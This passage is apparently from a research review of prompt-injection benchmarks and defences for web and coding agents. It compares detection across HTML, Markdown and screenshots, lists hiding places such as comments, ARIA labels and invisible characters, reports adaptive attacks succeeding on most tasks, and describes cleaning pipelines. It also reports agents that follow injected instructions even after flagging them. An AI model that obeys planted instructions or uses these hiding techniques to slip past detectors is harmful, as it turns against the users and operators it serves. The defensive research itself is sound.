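| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.85 | 90.07 | 90.74 | 22.71% | 19.18% | 17.50% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.22 | 89.54 | 87.44 | 25.32% | 20.98% | 27.64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 | 84.89 | 84.44 | 4.03% | 3.77% | 4.84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 79.97 | 79.51 | 83.23 | 45.94% | 33.29% | 26.37% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79.06 | 70.38 | 76.25 | 17.28% | 11.42% | 12.18% |
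| GPT-5.4 nano | 77.98 | 71.81 | 78.43 | 48.35% | 28.80% | 39.47% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.90 | 71.80 | 72.61 | 66.92% | 68.66% | 71.10% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 72.19 | 70.11 | 70.63 | 30.34% | 14.84% | 34.95% |

The ranking of models changes only modestly between page views, although Chen and colleagues emphasise the change. GPT-5.5 beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on HTML and loses to it on the other two views, but Kendall's rank correlation between the HTML and Markdown rankings is 0.79. Liu found correlations of only 0.01 and 0.28 between different benchmarks, so testing on the wrong kind of material is a bigger risk for a developer than testing on the wrong view of it.

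F1 also doesn't show whether the differences between views come from recall or FPR. The test has equal numbers of attacked and clean pages, so recall can be calculated from the published accuracy and FPR.

| Detector | Recall, HTML | Recall, Markdown | Change in recall (points) | Change in FPR (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.9% | 98.1% | −0.8 | −4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.1% | 97.7% | −0.4 | −3.5 |
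| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 97.1% | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.5% | 96.7% | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97.2% | 88.0% | −9.3 | −12.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 73.6% | 62.0% | −11.6 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 76.7% | 60.5% | −16.2 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 82.4% | 65.0% | −17.4 | −10.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 94.8% | 72.2% | −22.7 | −19.6 |

The first four models lost less than a point of recall in Markdown. The other five lost between 9 and 23 points, but they also flagged fewer clean pages, and GPT-OSS 20B and Flash-Lite were slightly more accurate overall on Markdown. So part of the drop is because these models flagged fewer Markdown pages, whether or not the pages contained an injection. A developer could correct this with a lower threshold if the models returned scores, but in this test they returned only yes or no.

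The detection prompt may have added to the gap. Chen and colleagues used the same prompt for every view, though it was written for finding injections in HTML and lists hiding places such as comments and data attributes. They also cut Markdown pages at 40,000 characters, which could have removed an injection near the end of a long page. That can't have happened often, because Sonnet 5 still caught 98% of the injections in Markdown.

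The losses also depended on the type of attack. In Markdown, recall fell by 13.69 to 15.91 points for three types that Chen and colleagues call preference overrides, tool-availability lures and role manipulation. It fell by only 4.17 points for attacks containing an explicit command to ignore earlier instructions. Both views contained the full text of the injection, so conversion hadn't deleted the payload.

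This is the closest thing so far to a test of wording and formatting together, and it suggests that the two interact. A blunt command is recognisable almost anywhere, while the weaker models seem to rely on the surrounding markup to recognise a subtler one. The requests themselves also differ between attack types, so wording may not be the whole reason. The subtler types are common, and role manipulation alone grew from 21.4% of the distinct injections in late 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026.

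### Injections that survive conversion

Converting a real page from HTML to Markdown often deletes an injection. BrowseSafe++ should contain no such cases, because Chen and colleagues kept a pair only if the injection appeared in all four views and the clean page looked harmless in all four. They used Claude Sonnet 5 to check that each injection was still present. When a pair failed, they moved the injection elsewhere on the page and tried again, dropping the pair after three failures. About 30% of the pairs from live websites were dropped at this stage, compared with 5% of those from the original BrowseSafe.

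The placement data doesn't quite fit this rule. It still lists 3,118 pairs (8.1%) with injections in places that a visitor normally can't see:

| Placement | Pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Data attribute | 712 |
| Structured data | 700 |
| Hidden text | 586 |
| Hidden form field | 486 |
| Semantic attribute | 388 |
| HTML comment | 246 |

Browsers don't display HTML comments or structured data, and most Markdown converters drop them, so an injection in either shouldn't appear in the screenshot or the Markdown.

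The detection results help explain the discrepancy, because they show that most of the supposedly hidden injections were in the Markdown. The test pages include 754 of these injections, or 8.2% of the total. If all of them had been missing from the Markdown, Sonnet 5's detection rate could have been at most 93.5%, made up of the other 91.8% and another 1.7% from false alarms on pages whose injection was gone, but its actual rate was 98.1%. Perhaps the labels record where each injection was before Chen and colleagues moved it, or their converter copies hidden text into the output.

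The same check is less conclusive for screenshots. The screenshot version of BrowseSafe-Guard caught 92.8% of the injections, barely above the 92.3% that is the most it could have caught if none of the hidden ones appeared in the screenshots. A detector is unlikely to catch every visible injection, so some of the "hidden" ones probably were visible, but it's unclear how many.

BrowseSafe++ is a poor test of hidden injections. Khodayari and colleagues found that 88% of the injections in their collection were invisible, while over 90% of those in BrowseSafe++ are visible. The benchmark measures whether a detector recognises a payload that has survived conversion, but it can't measure how many payloads survive, which depends on the converter and matters just as much to a developer.

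A detector can't catch an injection that is missing from the input it receives. Cao and colleagues tested the detector from the original BrowseSafe, which reads only HTML, on two outside benchmarks. It caught 94.77% of the injections in EIA, which are in the HTML, and none of those in Popup, which appear only in the screenshot.

Hidden injections aren't necessarily harder to detect than visible ones if the detector's input includes them. In the original BrowseSafe, models detected injections in HTML comments more easily than those in visible places such as page footers, according to The Decoder. This is perhaps because an instruction to an AI is more obviously out of place in a comment.

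### Checking several views at once

The models make different mistakes in different views, so a developer could check all three text views and flag the page if any raises an alarm. GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.70% of the attacks in its best single view and 87.68% in at least one of the three. For DeepSeek V3.1, checking all three views raised the detection rate by 9.38 percentage points over its best single view. Of the attacks GPT-OSS caught in any view, 18.49% raised an alarm in only one.

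This rule also combines the false alarms from all three views, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many clean pages it would flag. GPT-OSS had false alarm rates of 30.34%, 14.84% and 34.95% on the separate views. The combined rate must be between 34.95%, if every page falsely flagged in the other two views was also flagged in the view with the highest rate, and 80%, if no page was falsely flagged in more than one view. If the errors were independent, it would be 61%.

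The true figure is probably lower than 61%, because the model's decisions on attacked pages were clearly not independent. If they had been, combining the views would have caught about 97% of the attacks, well above 87.68%. But even at the minimum, 35% of clean pages would raise an alarm.

Without the combined FPR, we also can't tell whether the extra views are worth adding. Any change that makes a detector flag more pages tends to raise its recall, even just lowering the threshold on a single view. A fair comparison would test the combined views and a single view at the same FPR.

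Combining views doesn't seem worthwhile for BrowseSafe-Guard at its published thresholds. It already catches about 98% of the injections in HTML, so the other views could add at most about two percentage points, while its false positive rate would rise from 1.35% to at least 7.40%, the rate for Markdown alone.

### Detection from screenshots

Chen and colleagues tested only four general models on screenshots, none of them frontier models. The recall figures are again calculated from accuracy and FPR.

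| Detector | F1 | Recall | FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseSafe-Guard (screenshot version) | 93.32 | 93% | 6.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.70 | 83% | 28.08% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.81 | 64% | 33.83% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.53 | 25% | 6.72% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 34.46 | 23% | 12.47% |

Flash-Lite did nearly as well on screenshots as on text. GPT-5.4 nano caught 95% of the injections in HTML but only a quarter of them in screenshots. Its false alarm rate also fell, from 48% to 7%, so it flagged far fewer screenshots, with or without injections. It may have failed to read much of the text, since a full-page screenshot can be very long and its print small, but the test didn't check how well the models could read the pages.

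*SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) detects injections in screenshots by combining simple image statistics with text recognition. On the paper's own test, it had an F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for a prompted GPT-4o, and took 1.8 seconds per page, compared with 14.5 for GPT-4o. That test used different attacks and pages from BrowseSafe-Guard's, so the 0.75 isn't comparable with BrowseSafe-Guard's 93.32.

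A model that correctly flags a screenshot hasn't necessarily found the injection. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Lee and Choi (2026) gave six models a user's instruction and a screenshot, and asked them to flag and locate any text that would divert an agent from the instruction. Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-4-Scout were almost equally good at ranking attacked screenshots above the rest, with average precision scores of 0.752 and 0.751. But Qwen flagged and correctly located 42.6% of the attacks, while Llama did so for only 4.7%. Some of these failures were errors in reporting coordinates, and in others the model pointed at an unrelated part of the page.

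Lee and Choi then changed the user's instruction to ask for exactly what the model had quoted as an attack. This made the text harmless, so a model that compared it with the instruction should have stopped flagging it. GPT-5.6-luna did so in 99.9% of cases, but Qwen3-VL-32B did so in only 58.7%. Qwen3-VL-32B evidently reacted partly to how the text sounded, much as some text detectors react to alarming vocabulary.

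Screenshots also don't show where a link leads. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that adaptive attacks with concealed destinations succeeded about 92% of the time on average against the defences tested.

A detector can read two views of a page together. Cao and colleagues trained theirs on each page's HTML and screenshot, along with the user's task. The smaller version caught every injection in four outside benchmarks, including EIA and Popup, and raised false alarms on 0.2% to 0.4% of an agent's steps on ordinary tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 also did much better in their tests than in BrowseSafe++, flagging fewer than 20% of the harmless pages in their main test set when given both views and the task. The pages and the prompt also differed from those in BrowseSafe++, so the second view may explain only part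 of the improvement.

### Training on pairs

Both versions of BrowseSafe-Guard, for text and for screenshots, have 0.8 billion parameters and learned from 29,500 of the pairs. The detector gives each page a score f, where a positive score means that an injection is more likely than not. Training adjusts the detector to make the following loss as small as possible, where x⁺ is the attacked page and x⁻ its clean copy:

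L = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is the usual penalty for a wrong classification. It equals ln(1 + e^(−f)) for an attacked page and ln(1 + e^f) for a clean one, so it's large when the detector is confidently wrong. The first half of the formula averages this penalty over the two pages.

The second half compares the pages with each other. It is small when the attacked page outscores the clean one by well over the margin m. Softplus(z) is ln(1 + e^z), a smooth curve that is close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. The weight λ sets how much the comparison counts. For the text detector, λ is 0.75 and m is 0.5.

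If an attacked page and a clean page were both full of legitimate instructions such as "sign in" and "click here", and the detector scored the attacked page 2.0 and the clean page 1.0, it would flag both.

- The penalty is 0.127 for the attacked page, which is correct, and 1.313 for the clean page, which is a false alarm. Their average is 0.720.
- The comparison term is softplus(0.5 − 2.0 + 1.0), or softplus(−0.5), which is 0.474. Multiplied by 0.75, it adds 0.356.
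- The total loss is 1.076.

If training lowers the clean page's score to −1.0 and leaves the injected page's score unchanged, the total falls to 0.279. Lowering both scores by the same amount would not change the comparison term. The detector can reduce that term only by responding to a difference between the two pages, which is limited to the injection and any traces its insertion left. Chen and colleagues don't report results for a detector trained without the comparison term, so it's unclear how much the term contributes beyond the matched data.

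The text detector was trained on a short stretch of the page around the injection and the same stretch of the clean copy. In use, it scores overlapping windows of 512 tokens and takes the highest score, so an injection's position on the page shouldn't matter. Using windows also avoids the cutoff that makes some small detectors skip most of a long page.

The detector's F1 is 98.29 on HTML, the best in the test by a wide margin, but about 93 on the other two text views. The gap is larger at a stricter threshold, which Chen and colleagues chose to keep false alarms near 1%. At that threshold, the detector caught about 97% of the injections in HTML and about 83.5% in each of the other two views.

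Unfamiliar formatting can't easily explain this gap, because the detector trained on all three text views of the same pages. The HTML must contain something that helps the detector. It could be a legitimate clue, such as the kind of element that holds the injection. It could also be a trace that Chen and colleagues left in the markup when they inserted the injection, which the simpler views would remove and a real attack might not have. Inserting harmless passages the same way would show which explanation is right.

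BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on injections in a narrow range of placements, mostly visible ones, so its results may not carry over to pages where most injections are hidden. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) explains that a model can fail to learn relevant features that don't vary between the counterfactual pairs in its training data.

### Following an injection after flagging it

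Detection in any view is useful only if something acts on it. In the Markdown detection test, the models flagged 74% of the injections that they followed as agents. That is close to the average of nearly 80% that they flagged across all attacked Markdown pages, so flagging an injection may have had little to do with following it.

Gupta and Tembey similarly distinguish recognising that an instruction is suspicious from being influenced by it. They cite the BASIS study, which trained separate probes on a model's internal activity to detect whether an injection was present and whether the model would comply.

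GPT-6 Astra both flagged and followed the injection on 1.6% of pages, compared with 2.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, 15.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 19.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. The model that judged the responses counted any movement towards the injected instruction as following it, even if the attack failed. The agents' prompt also told them to complete every step without pausing for confirmation, which may have made them more compliant.

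Attack success rates were much lower in a stricter test by Chen and colleagues, who ran seven agents on 1,024 tasks and counted an attack as successful only if it achieved its full goal. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks, depending on the agent.

Those low rates are weak evidence that the models can resist a determined attacker. When Chen and colleagues allowed up to 64 attempts with revised injections, the success rate rose to 30.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% for GPT-5.5 and between 78.8% and 95.4% for the other five models. They did not target GPT-6 Astra or any Fable model.

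Placed in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections but only slightly reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks, from 93.6% of tasks to 84.2%. It also flagged 6.9% of the clean pages, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%.

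## Which formats do the benchmarks test?

The main benchmarks cover web pages, emails, tables, tool outputs, screenshots, software projects and a few PDFs. But in most of them, the wording of the payload or the text around it changes along with the format, so a low score on one kind of input doesn't show that the format caused it. BrowseSafe++ comes closest to isolating the format.

Two of the benchmarks are new to this comparison. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) presents OpenRAG-Soc, which tests systems that retrieve web pages and answer questions from them. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that carry out software tasks by running terminal commands.

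| Benchmark | Formats and carriers | Hidden or visible payloads | Same payload in several carriers? | Harmless formatted controls? | What it scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIPIA | Emails, tables, programming answers | Visible | Partly (emails and tables share attacks) | Yes, clean documents | Main models |
| InjecAgent | Simulated tool responses | Not applicable | Across tools | No | Agents |
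| AgentDojo | Tool outputs in YAML | Not applicable | Across fields, all in YAML | Yes, runs without attacks | Agents |
| NotInject | Short prompts | No payloads | No payloads | Harmless but mostly unformatted | Detectors |
| WAInjectBench | Text passages, images, screenshots | Both | Partly (text and screenshot) | Yes, but not matched page by page | Detectors |
| BrowseSafe (2025) | HTML pages | Both | No | Yes, with harmless look-alike elements | Detectors |
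| BrowseSafe++ | HTML, Markdown, accessibility trees, screenshots | Mostly visible | Yes, in all four views | Yes, a clean copy of each page | Detectors and agents |
| OpenRAG-Soc | Five web carriers, plus some PDF and SVG files | Both | Not reported | Yes, a control for each page | Main models |
| INFUSE | File names, files, settings, terminal output, archives | Not applicable | Partly | Yes, runs without attacks | Agents |

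"Not applicable" marks material that the user rarely sees, such as tool outputs. Benchmarks that score agents or main models can still supply test material for detectors, as BIPIA and AgentDojo did for Liu.

### Placement in the original BrowseSafe

The original BrowseSafe (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, November 2025) gives the most detailed results by carrier. Its test set has 3,680 HTML pages, half of which contain an injection. The paper reports balanced accuracy for more than 20 detectors, though many are the same model at different reasoning settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of injected pages caught and the share of harmless pages passed, so guessing would score 50%.

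| Placement | Injected test pages | Average balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data attribute | 276 | 91.6% |
| Hidden form field | 104 | 91.6% |
| HTML comment | 127 | 90.9% |
| Hidden text | 169 | 87.4% |
| Semantic attribute, such as an image description | 105 | 86.8% |
| List item | 9 | 81.3% |
| Paragraph | 1,028 | about 75% |
| Table cell | 2 | 71.1% |
| Footer | 15 | 69.1% |

The figures for footers and table cells are the lowest, but they are based on 17 pages. The researchers had planned a wider spread of visible placements, but 876 times a page had no suitable place for the one they wanted, so they rewrote a paragraph instead.

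The gap between comments and paragraphs is based on far more pages. If the researchers scored every placement against the same harmless pages, a gap of nearly 16 points in balanced accuracy means that the detection rate was about 31 percentage points lower for injections in paragraphs than for those in comments. The larger Prompt Guard 2's scores imply that it caught a little over half of the injections in comments and almost none of those in paragraphs.

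The carrier may not be the only reason, because the researchers also wrote the hidden and visible injections differently. They inserted the hidden ones as fixed text, but had a language model rewrite part of the page so that the visible ones blended in. Prompt Guard 2 looks for explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, so the rewriting alone could have caused it to miss the visible ones. Across all placements, average accuracy was 84.6% for explicitly worded attacks and 75.3% for the most camouflaged ones. The BrowseSafe paper doesn't compare placements within one style of wording, which would help to separate the effect of placement from that of wording.

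The researchers also added distractors, harmless elements such as ordinary comments and hidden fields holding security tokens, which resemble common carriers. Both injected and harmless pages contain them, so a detector can't succeed just by checking for comments. Average accuracy was 90.5% on pages without distractors and 81.3% on pages with three. The researchers conclude that many detectors mistake the structure of a complex page for malicious intent.

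The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. Only 44 test pages had no distractors, and none had one or two. From four distractors to twelve, accuracy stayed between 79.6% and 83.1% with no steady decline. If the detector treated each extra element as a warning sign, its accuracy should have kept falling. Balanced accuracy also doesn't show whether the initial drop came from false alarms or missed injections.

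The detector the researchers trained themselves gives a better sign that carriers matter. They retrained it several times, each time leaving certain websites, attack types or placements out of the training data and testing on those. Its F1 score was 0.905 in the ordinary test, 0.935 on unfamiliar websites, 0.863 on unfamiliar attack types and 0.788 on unfamiliar placements. Unfamiliar placements therefore lowered its score more than unfamiliar attacks did. But even here, leaving out a placement may also have left out a way of writing the payload.

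### What a controlled test needs

The figures in the next table are invented. They show how a detector might score on four sets of injections if a developer changed one thing at a time.

| Set | Payload | Carrier | Host text | Share caught (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Blunt command | HTML comment | Shop page | 90% |
| B | Blunt command | Table cell | Shop page | 85% |
| C | Polite request | Table cell | Shop page | 55% |
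| D | Polite request | Table cell | News article | 50% |

Sets A and D differ in carrier, wording and kind of host page, and their results differ by 40 points. Sets B and C show that the wording accounts for 30 of those points, and the carrier and host page for 5 each. A benchmark containing only A and D would show the gap between comments and table cells but not its causes, so a developer could easily conclude that tables hide payloads from the detector. Adding more formats wouldn't fix this if each one brought its own payloads and pages.

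Four sets are still too few, because the effect of one change can depend on another. In BrowseSafe++, moving from HTML to Markdown reduced detection much more for subtle attacks than for blunt commands. In the invented example, moving the polite request from a comment to a table cell might lower detection by 20 points, even though the same move lowered it by only 5 points for the blunt command. Covering every combination of two wordings, two carriers and two host pages takes eight sets.

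The test also needs harmless text in each carrier. Otherwise a detector that flagged every page with a table would score very well on sets B, C and D. The harmless text should have about the same length and position as the payload, since Kale and Vishwanath found that classifiers can use both as shortcuts. The developer should keep the detector's threshold fixed across carriers and report false alarms for each one.

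BrowseSafe++ meets most of these conditions, although its clean pages have nothing where the injection was. Guo and Wei's OpenRAG-Soc has some of the same features. Its 6,200 pages include 1,330 with hidden text, 1,280 with text positioned off-screen, 1,280 with image descriptions, 980 with labels for screen readers and 1,330 with invisible characters. Each page has a control version, and the collection also includes harmless pages that contain instructions.

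The counts are unequal, so OpenRAG-Soc probably doesn't put every payload in every carrier. It measures whether the model that answers the question follows the payload, so a difference between carriers could come from the retrieval step, which selects the passages, or from the model. That difference wouldn't show what a detector would catch.

### The same attacks as text and as images

*WAInjectBench* comes close to a controlled comparison in one respect, because it uses GPT-4o to check both text and images with nearly the same prompt. Its samples come from published attacks on web agents. The text detectors received the passage containing the attack, and the image detectors received a screenshot of the page. The table shows how much GPT-4o caught. The text figures for VPI and VWA-Adv combine two groups that the paper reports separately.

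| Attack | Caught as text | Caught in screenshots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EIA (page elements with explicit instructions) | 91.9% | 77.6% |
| VPI (pop-ups, emails and messages) | 86.9% | 93.8% |
| WASP (forum posts and software issue reports) | 60.7% | 92.9% |
| Pop-up | 0.9% | 75.5% |
| VWA-Adv (subtly altered product images) | 12.8% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o flagged 0.1% of the harmless passages and 0.2% of the harmless images, so a greater tendency to flag inputs doesn't explain its better results on three of the screenshot tests. For VWA-Adv, the text is another model's caption for the altered image. The alterations are too slight to see, but some captions contain an instruction that a text detector can read.

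The contrast is greatest for pop-ups. The researchers suggest that other text in the pop-up obscures the instruction. Another possibility is that the passage, read alone, looks like an ordinary label asking the visitor to click something, while the screenshot shows a box covering the page. The text detector isn't given the position of the words on the page. To isolate the effect of the format, the comparison would have to give the text detector the text of the whole page, which the screenshot contains.

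Other detectors did well on one attack and failed on another. Prompt Guard 2 caught all 62 of the EIA passages with explicit instructions but none of the WASP or VPI passages. DataSentinel caught 98% of the same EIA passages and 86% of VPI's web page text, but no WASP posts. No text detector caught more than 9% of the passages without an explicit instruction, many of which only make a false claim, such as a wrong price.

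The researchers also kept the carrier fixed and reworded the WASP posts to remove explicit instructions. GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%. In the main test, it had detected 61% of the original posts, so repeated runs can evidently differ by about ten points, but this drop is much larger. A small classifier trained on WASP posts caught 90% of other WASP posts and nothing from any other attack.

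All these rates are for single passages or images. A combination of the researchers' text detectors flagged 2.5% of harmless comments and issue reports. Whole pages have nearly seven such passages each on average, so the researchers estimate that the combination would flag 15.5% of them.

EIA puts each of its 62 explicit instructions in eight locations on a page, which produces 496 screenshots. It reports only one combined detection rate for the eight locations, so its results don't show whether placement affects detection.

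### Files, logs and terminal output

INFUSE tests injections in places that browser benchmarks leave out. An agent receives one of 40 software tasks, such as fixing a bug or setting up a server, and works in a sandbox by running one command at a time. Nguyen and colleagues plant payloads in five kinds of place: file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. They also record how the agent came to read each piece of text, using twelve types of surface that include log files, error messages, network activity and the history of a code repository.

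The researchers wrote 56 attacks and tested 19 models in 26,220 runs without defences. The attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so the figure may not reflect resistance to the attacks.

The paper breaks down attack success by model, task and type of harm, but despite the detailed records, it gives no rates by surface. Such rates would be hard to interpret anyway, because each attack has its own wording and its own list of suitable surfaces, and can run only on tasks that offer one of them. The position of the attacks also varies little, since 50 of the 56 come at the end of the text that contains them.

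Nguyen and colleagues also tested two external guardrails, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. Each checked text before the agent read it, and a placeholder replaced any text the guardrail flagged. For this test the researchers chose 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. The table gives the average ASR for five agents.

| Defence | ASR |
| --- | --- |
| None | 58.2% |
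| Llama Guard 3 | 44.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.8% |
| Rewriting the text in neutral language | 41.9% |
| Labels marking the source of the text, with a warning | 25.7% |
| Repeated reminders to follow only the user's task | 14.3% |

The guardrails stopped about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, far fewer than the simple reminders did. The comparison isn't exact, because the last three defences covered only seven of the ten tasks for four of the five agents. An AI judge also decided which attacks had succeeded. In a sample weighted towards difficult cases, it missed 24 of the 60 runs in which human reviewers thought the agent had obeyed the payload.

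The guardrail results are weak evidence about formatting. The researchers prompted both guardrails, which are general safety classifiers, to look for injections, but they didn't test a specialised detector such as Prompt Guard 2. They also didn't give the guardrails the same payloads in plain prose, and the paper doesn't report how many payloads the guardrails flagged or their false-positive rates.

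The source labels leave the original text unchanged, but they don't test format alone, because the researchers also added a warning not to follow instructions from untrusted data. That warning may have caused much of the effect.

The same model and payload can also give quite different results depending on the software that controls how the agent reads and acts on the text. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 102 (22%) succeeded again.

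### Formats with little coverage

Table cells are the clearest example of a format that the benchmarks barely test. The original BrowseSafe test set has only two injections in table cells, both in HTML. BIPIA includes many tables, but Nguyen and colleagues describe its method as joining a malicious string to the prompt, so the payload probably comes before or after the table more often than inside a cell. BrowseSafe++ is the best available source for testing Markdown tables, because it includes injections in table cells and provides every page in Markdown. Its overall Markdown score doesn't measure how well a detector handles tables, because most of the injections are elsewhere on the page.

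The original BrowseSafe, WAInjectBench, OpenRAG-Soc and INFUSE have no separate category for nested code blocks, spreadsheets or reference links (Markdown links whose address appears elsewhere in the document). BrowseSafe does include 168 test pages with an attack in a link's address, and INFUSE plants payloads in project files. Neither shows what happens when one code block contains another, or when a payload is in one cell of a large spreadsheet. Other researchers may have tested these formats separately.

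At least one benchmark, *CrackedPDFs*, is devoted to PDFs, so the wider research does cover them. Among the benchmarks compared here, OpenRAG-Soc includes about 200 files in PDF and SVG (a drawing format). It extracts only the text layer of the PDFs. This can test whether a payload in the extracted text affects the model, but it is a weak test of the parts that extraction may skip, such as annotations, form fields and document properties.

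## Does cleaning or parsing the markup first close the gap?

Cleaning a page before a model reads it stops nearly all injections hidden in its markup, but hardly any in the visible text. The general approach, canonicalization, converts inputs that look the same to a reader into one standard form. For pages and documents, it combines sanitization, which removes hidden elements and risky markup, with Unicode normalization, which replaces variant characters with standard ones. The pipelines discussed here also strip invisible characters.

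### Four stages of cleaning

Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, built an open-source pipeline of this kind for résumés sent to an AI screener. To illustrate its stages, suppose the library notice had one payload in its visible text, another in a comment, and an invisible character (shown here as a dot) in the word "library".

| Stage | Text after the stage |
| --- | --- |
| Source | `<p>The lib·rary closes at <strong>6 pm</strong>. [PAYLOAD 1]</p> <!-- [PAYLOAD 2] -->` |
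| 1. Strip the markup | The lib·rary closes at 6 pm. [PAYLOAD 1] |
| 2. Normalize the characters | The library closes at 6 pm. [PAYLOAD 1] |
| 3. Redact known phrasings | The library closes at 6 pm. [REMOVED] |
| 4. Fence the result | [DATA BEGINS] The library closes at 6 pm. [REMOVED] [DATA ENDS] |

The first stage keeps only the text that a browser would display, so the comment disappears along with any hidden elements, metadata and scripts. The second deletes invisible formatting characters and converts look-alikes, such as a Cyrillic "а", to the Latin letters they resemble. The second stage has to run before the third, which searches for typical injection phrases and can't match a word that an invisible character has split. A reworded payload gets through the third stage unchanged.

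The fourth stage puts the remaining text between two markers, and the operator uses the prompt to tell the model never to follow instructions between them. The pipeline first deletes any copies of the markers from the résumé so an applicant can't end the block early.

A detector runs alongside these stages and checks the original document for text that the styling hides, for invisible or look-alike characters, and for sentences addressed to the evaluator. Barach recommends sending flagged résumés to a person instead of rejecting them.

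Barach tested the pipeline on 104 synthetic résumés, 72 of which contained payloads. The payloads used nine hiding techniques, counting plain visible text as one, and half of the payloads avoided well-known phrasings. The detector caught 68 of the 72 and flagged none of the 32 clean résumés. All four misses were reworded payloads in visible text. With only 32 clean résumés, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 9%. Real résumés are also messier, and Zhang and colleagues found that some of the hidden text in the ones they studied was an accident of formatting.

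Barach also switched stages off to see what each one contributed.

| Stages in use | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| None | 100% |
| Redaction only | 61.1% |
| Markup stripping only | 33.3% |
| Stripping, normalization and redaction | 16.7% |
| Fence only | 0% |
| All four | 0% |

These percentages follow almost entirely from the design of the test, which has eight résumés for each hiding technique. Stripping the markup defeats six of the nine techniques, leaving 24 attacks out of 72, or 33.3%. Normalization and redaction then remove the half of those attacks that use well-known phrasings, leaving 12, or 16.7% of the original 72.

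The 0% for the fence is an assumption, because Barach used a simulated screener, a program that follows every instruction outside the fence and none inside it. Barach acknowledges this and expects a real model to follow some of the instructions inside the fence. The test shows that the stages work as designed, but it doesn't measure their effect on a real language model.

### Attack success by carrier

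Guo and Wei ran that kind of test with OpenRAG-Soc, their benchmark for systems that answer questions from retrieved web pages. The pipeline had no detector, so the table gives the main model's ASR.

| Carrier | No defence | Sanitization | Normalization | All defences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden text | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
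| Image descriptions (alt text) | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Screen-reader labels (ARIA) | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Sanitization worked on three of the four markup carriers and normalization worked on invisible characters, with almost no overlap. Neither affected the fourth markup carrier, ARIA labels. Sanitization probably failed there because DOMPurify, the sanitizer Guo and Wei used, keeps these labels by default.

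Even where sanitization helped, about a third of the attacks still succeeded. Many of these may come from the visible variants, which make up half of the benchmark's pages, because a sanitizer is supposed to keep visible text.

Cleaning also doesn't fully explain the final ASR of 4.7%. The "all defences" setup includes a prompt that requires a citation for every sentence of the answer, and the system regenerates any sentence without one. If sanitization and normalization together reduced ASR for each carrier only as much as the better of the two did alone, the average ASR would be about 10%. The citation rule presumably accounts for most of the drop from there to 4.7%.

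Guo and Wei sorted the attacks that still succeeded after the defences. In 49% of them, the payload was an instruction in the body text, and in 31% it used invisible or look-alike characters inside code. In the remaining 20%, the user's question resembled the task in the payload. The defences ranked in the same order on 2,350 pages from real blogs, documentation and forums. Using all of them together on these pages cut the attack success rate from 22.7% to 4.3%.

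In *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution* (November 2026), Ghadamyari and Habibi repeated the experiment on new pages because Guo and Wei's were not available. They built 1,000 forum pages from Reddit threads and put a harmless payload in each, such as a request to switch languages or insert a marker word, so that a program could check whether the model had obeyed. They used the original five carriers and four new ones: plain visible text, look-alike letters, code blocks and the titles of SVG drawings. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the results cover the 986 questions for which the system retrieved the attacked page.

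Sanitization and normalization together cut the attack success rate from 27.9% to 13.1%. After cleaning, payloads in hidden text, off-screen text, image descriptions, ARIA labels and SVG titles succeeded 0% or 1% of the time. But the rate for visible text fell only from 43% to 40%, because sanitizers leave visible sentences in place regardless of their content. The rate also changed little for look-alike letters (20% to 17%) and code blocks (25% to 26%).

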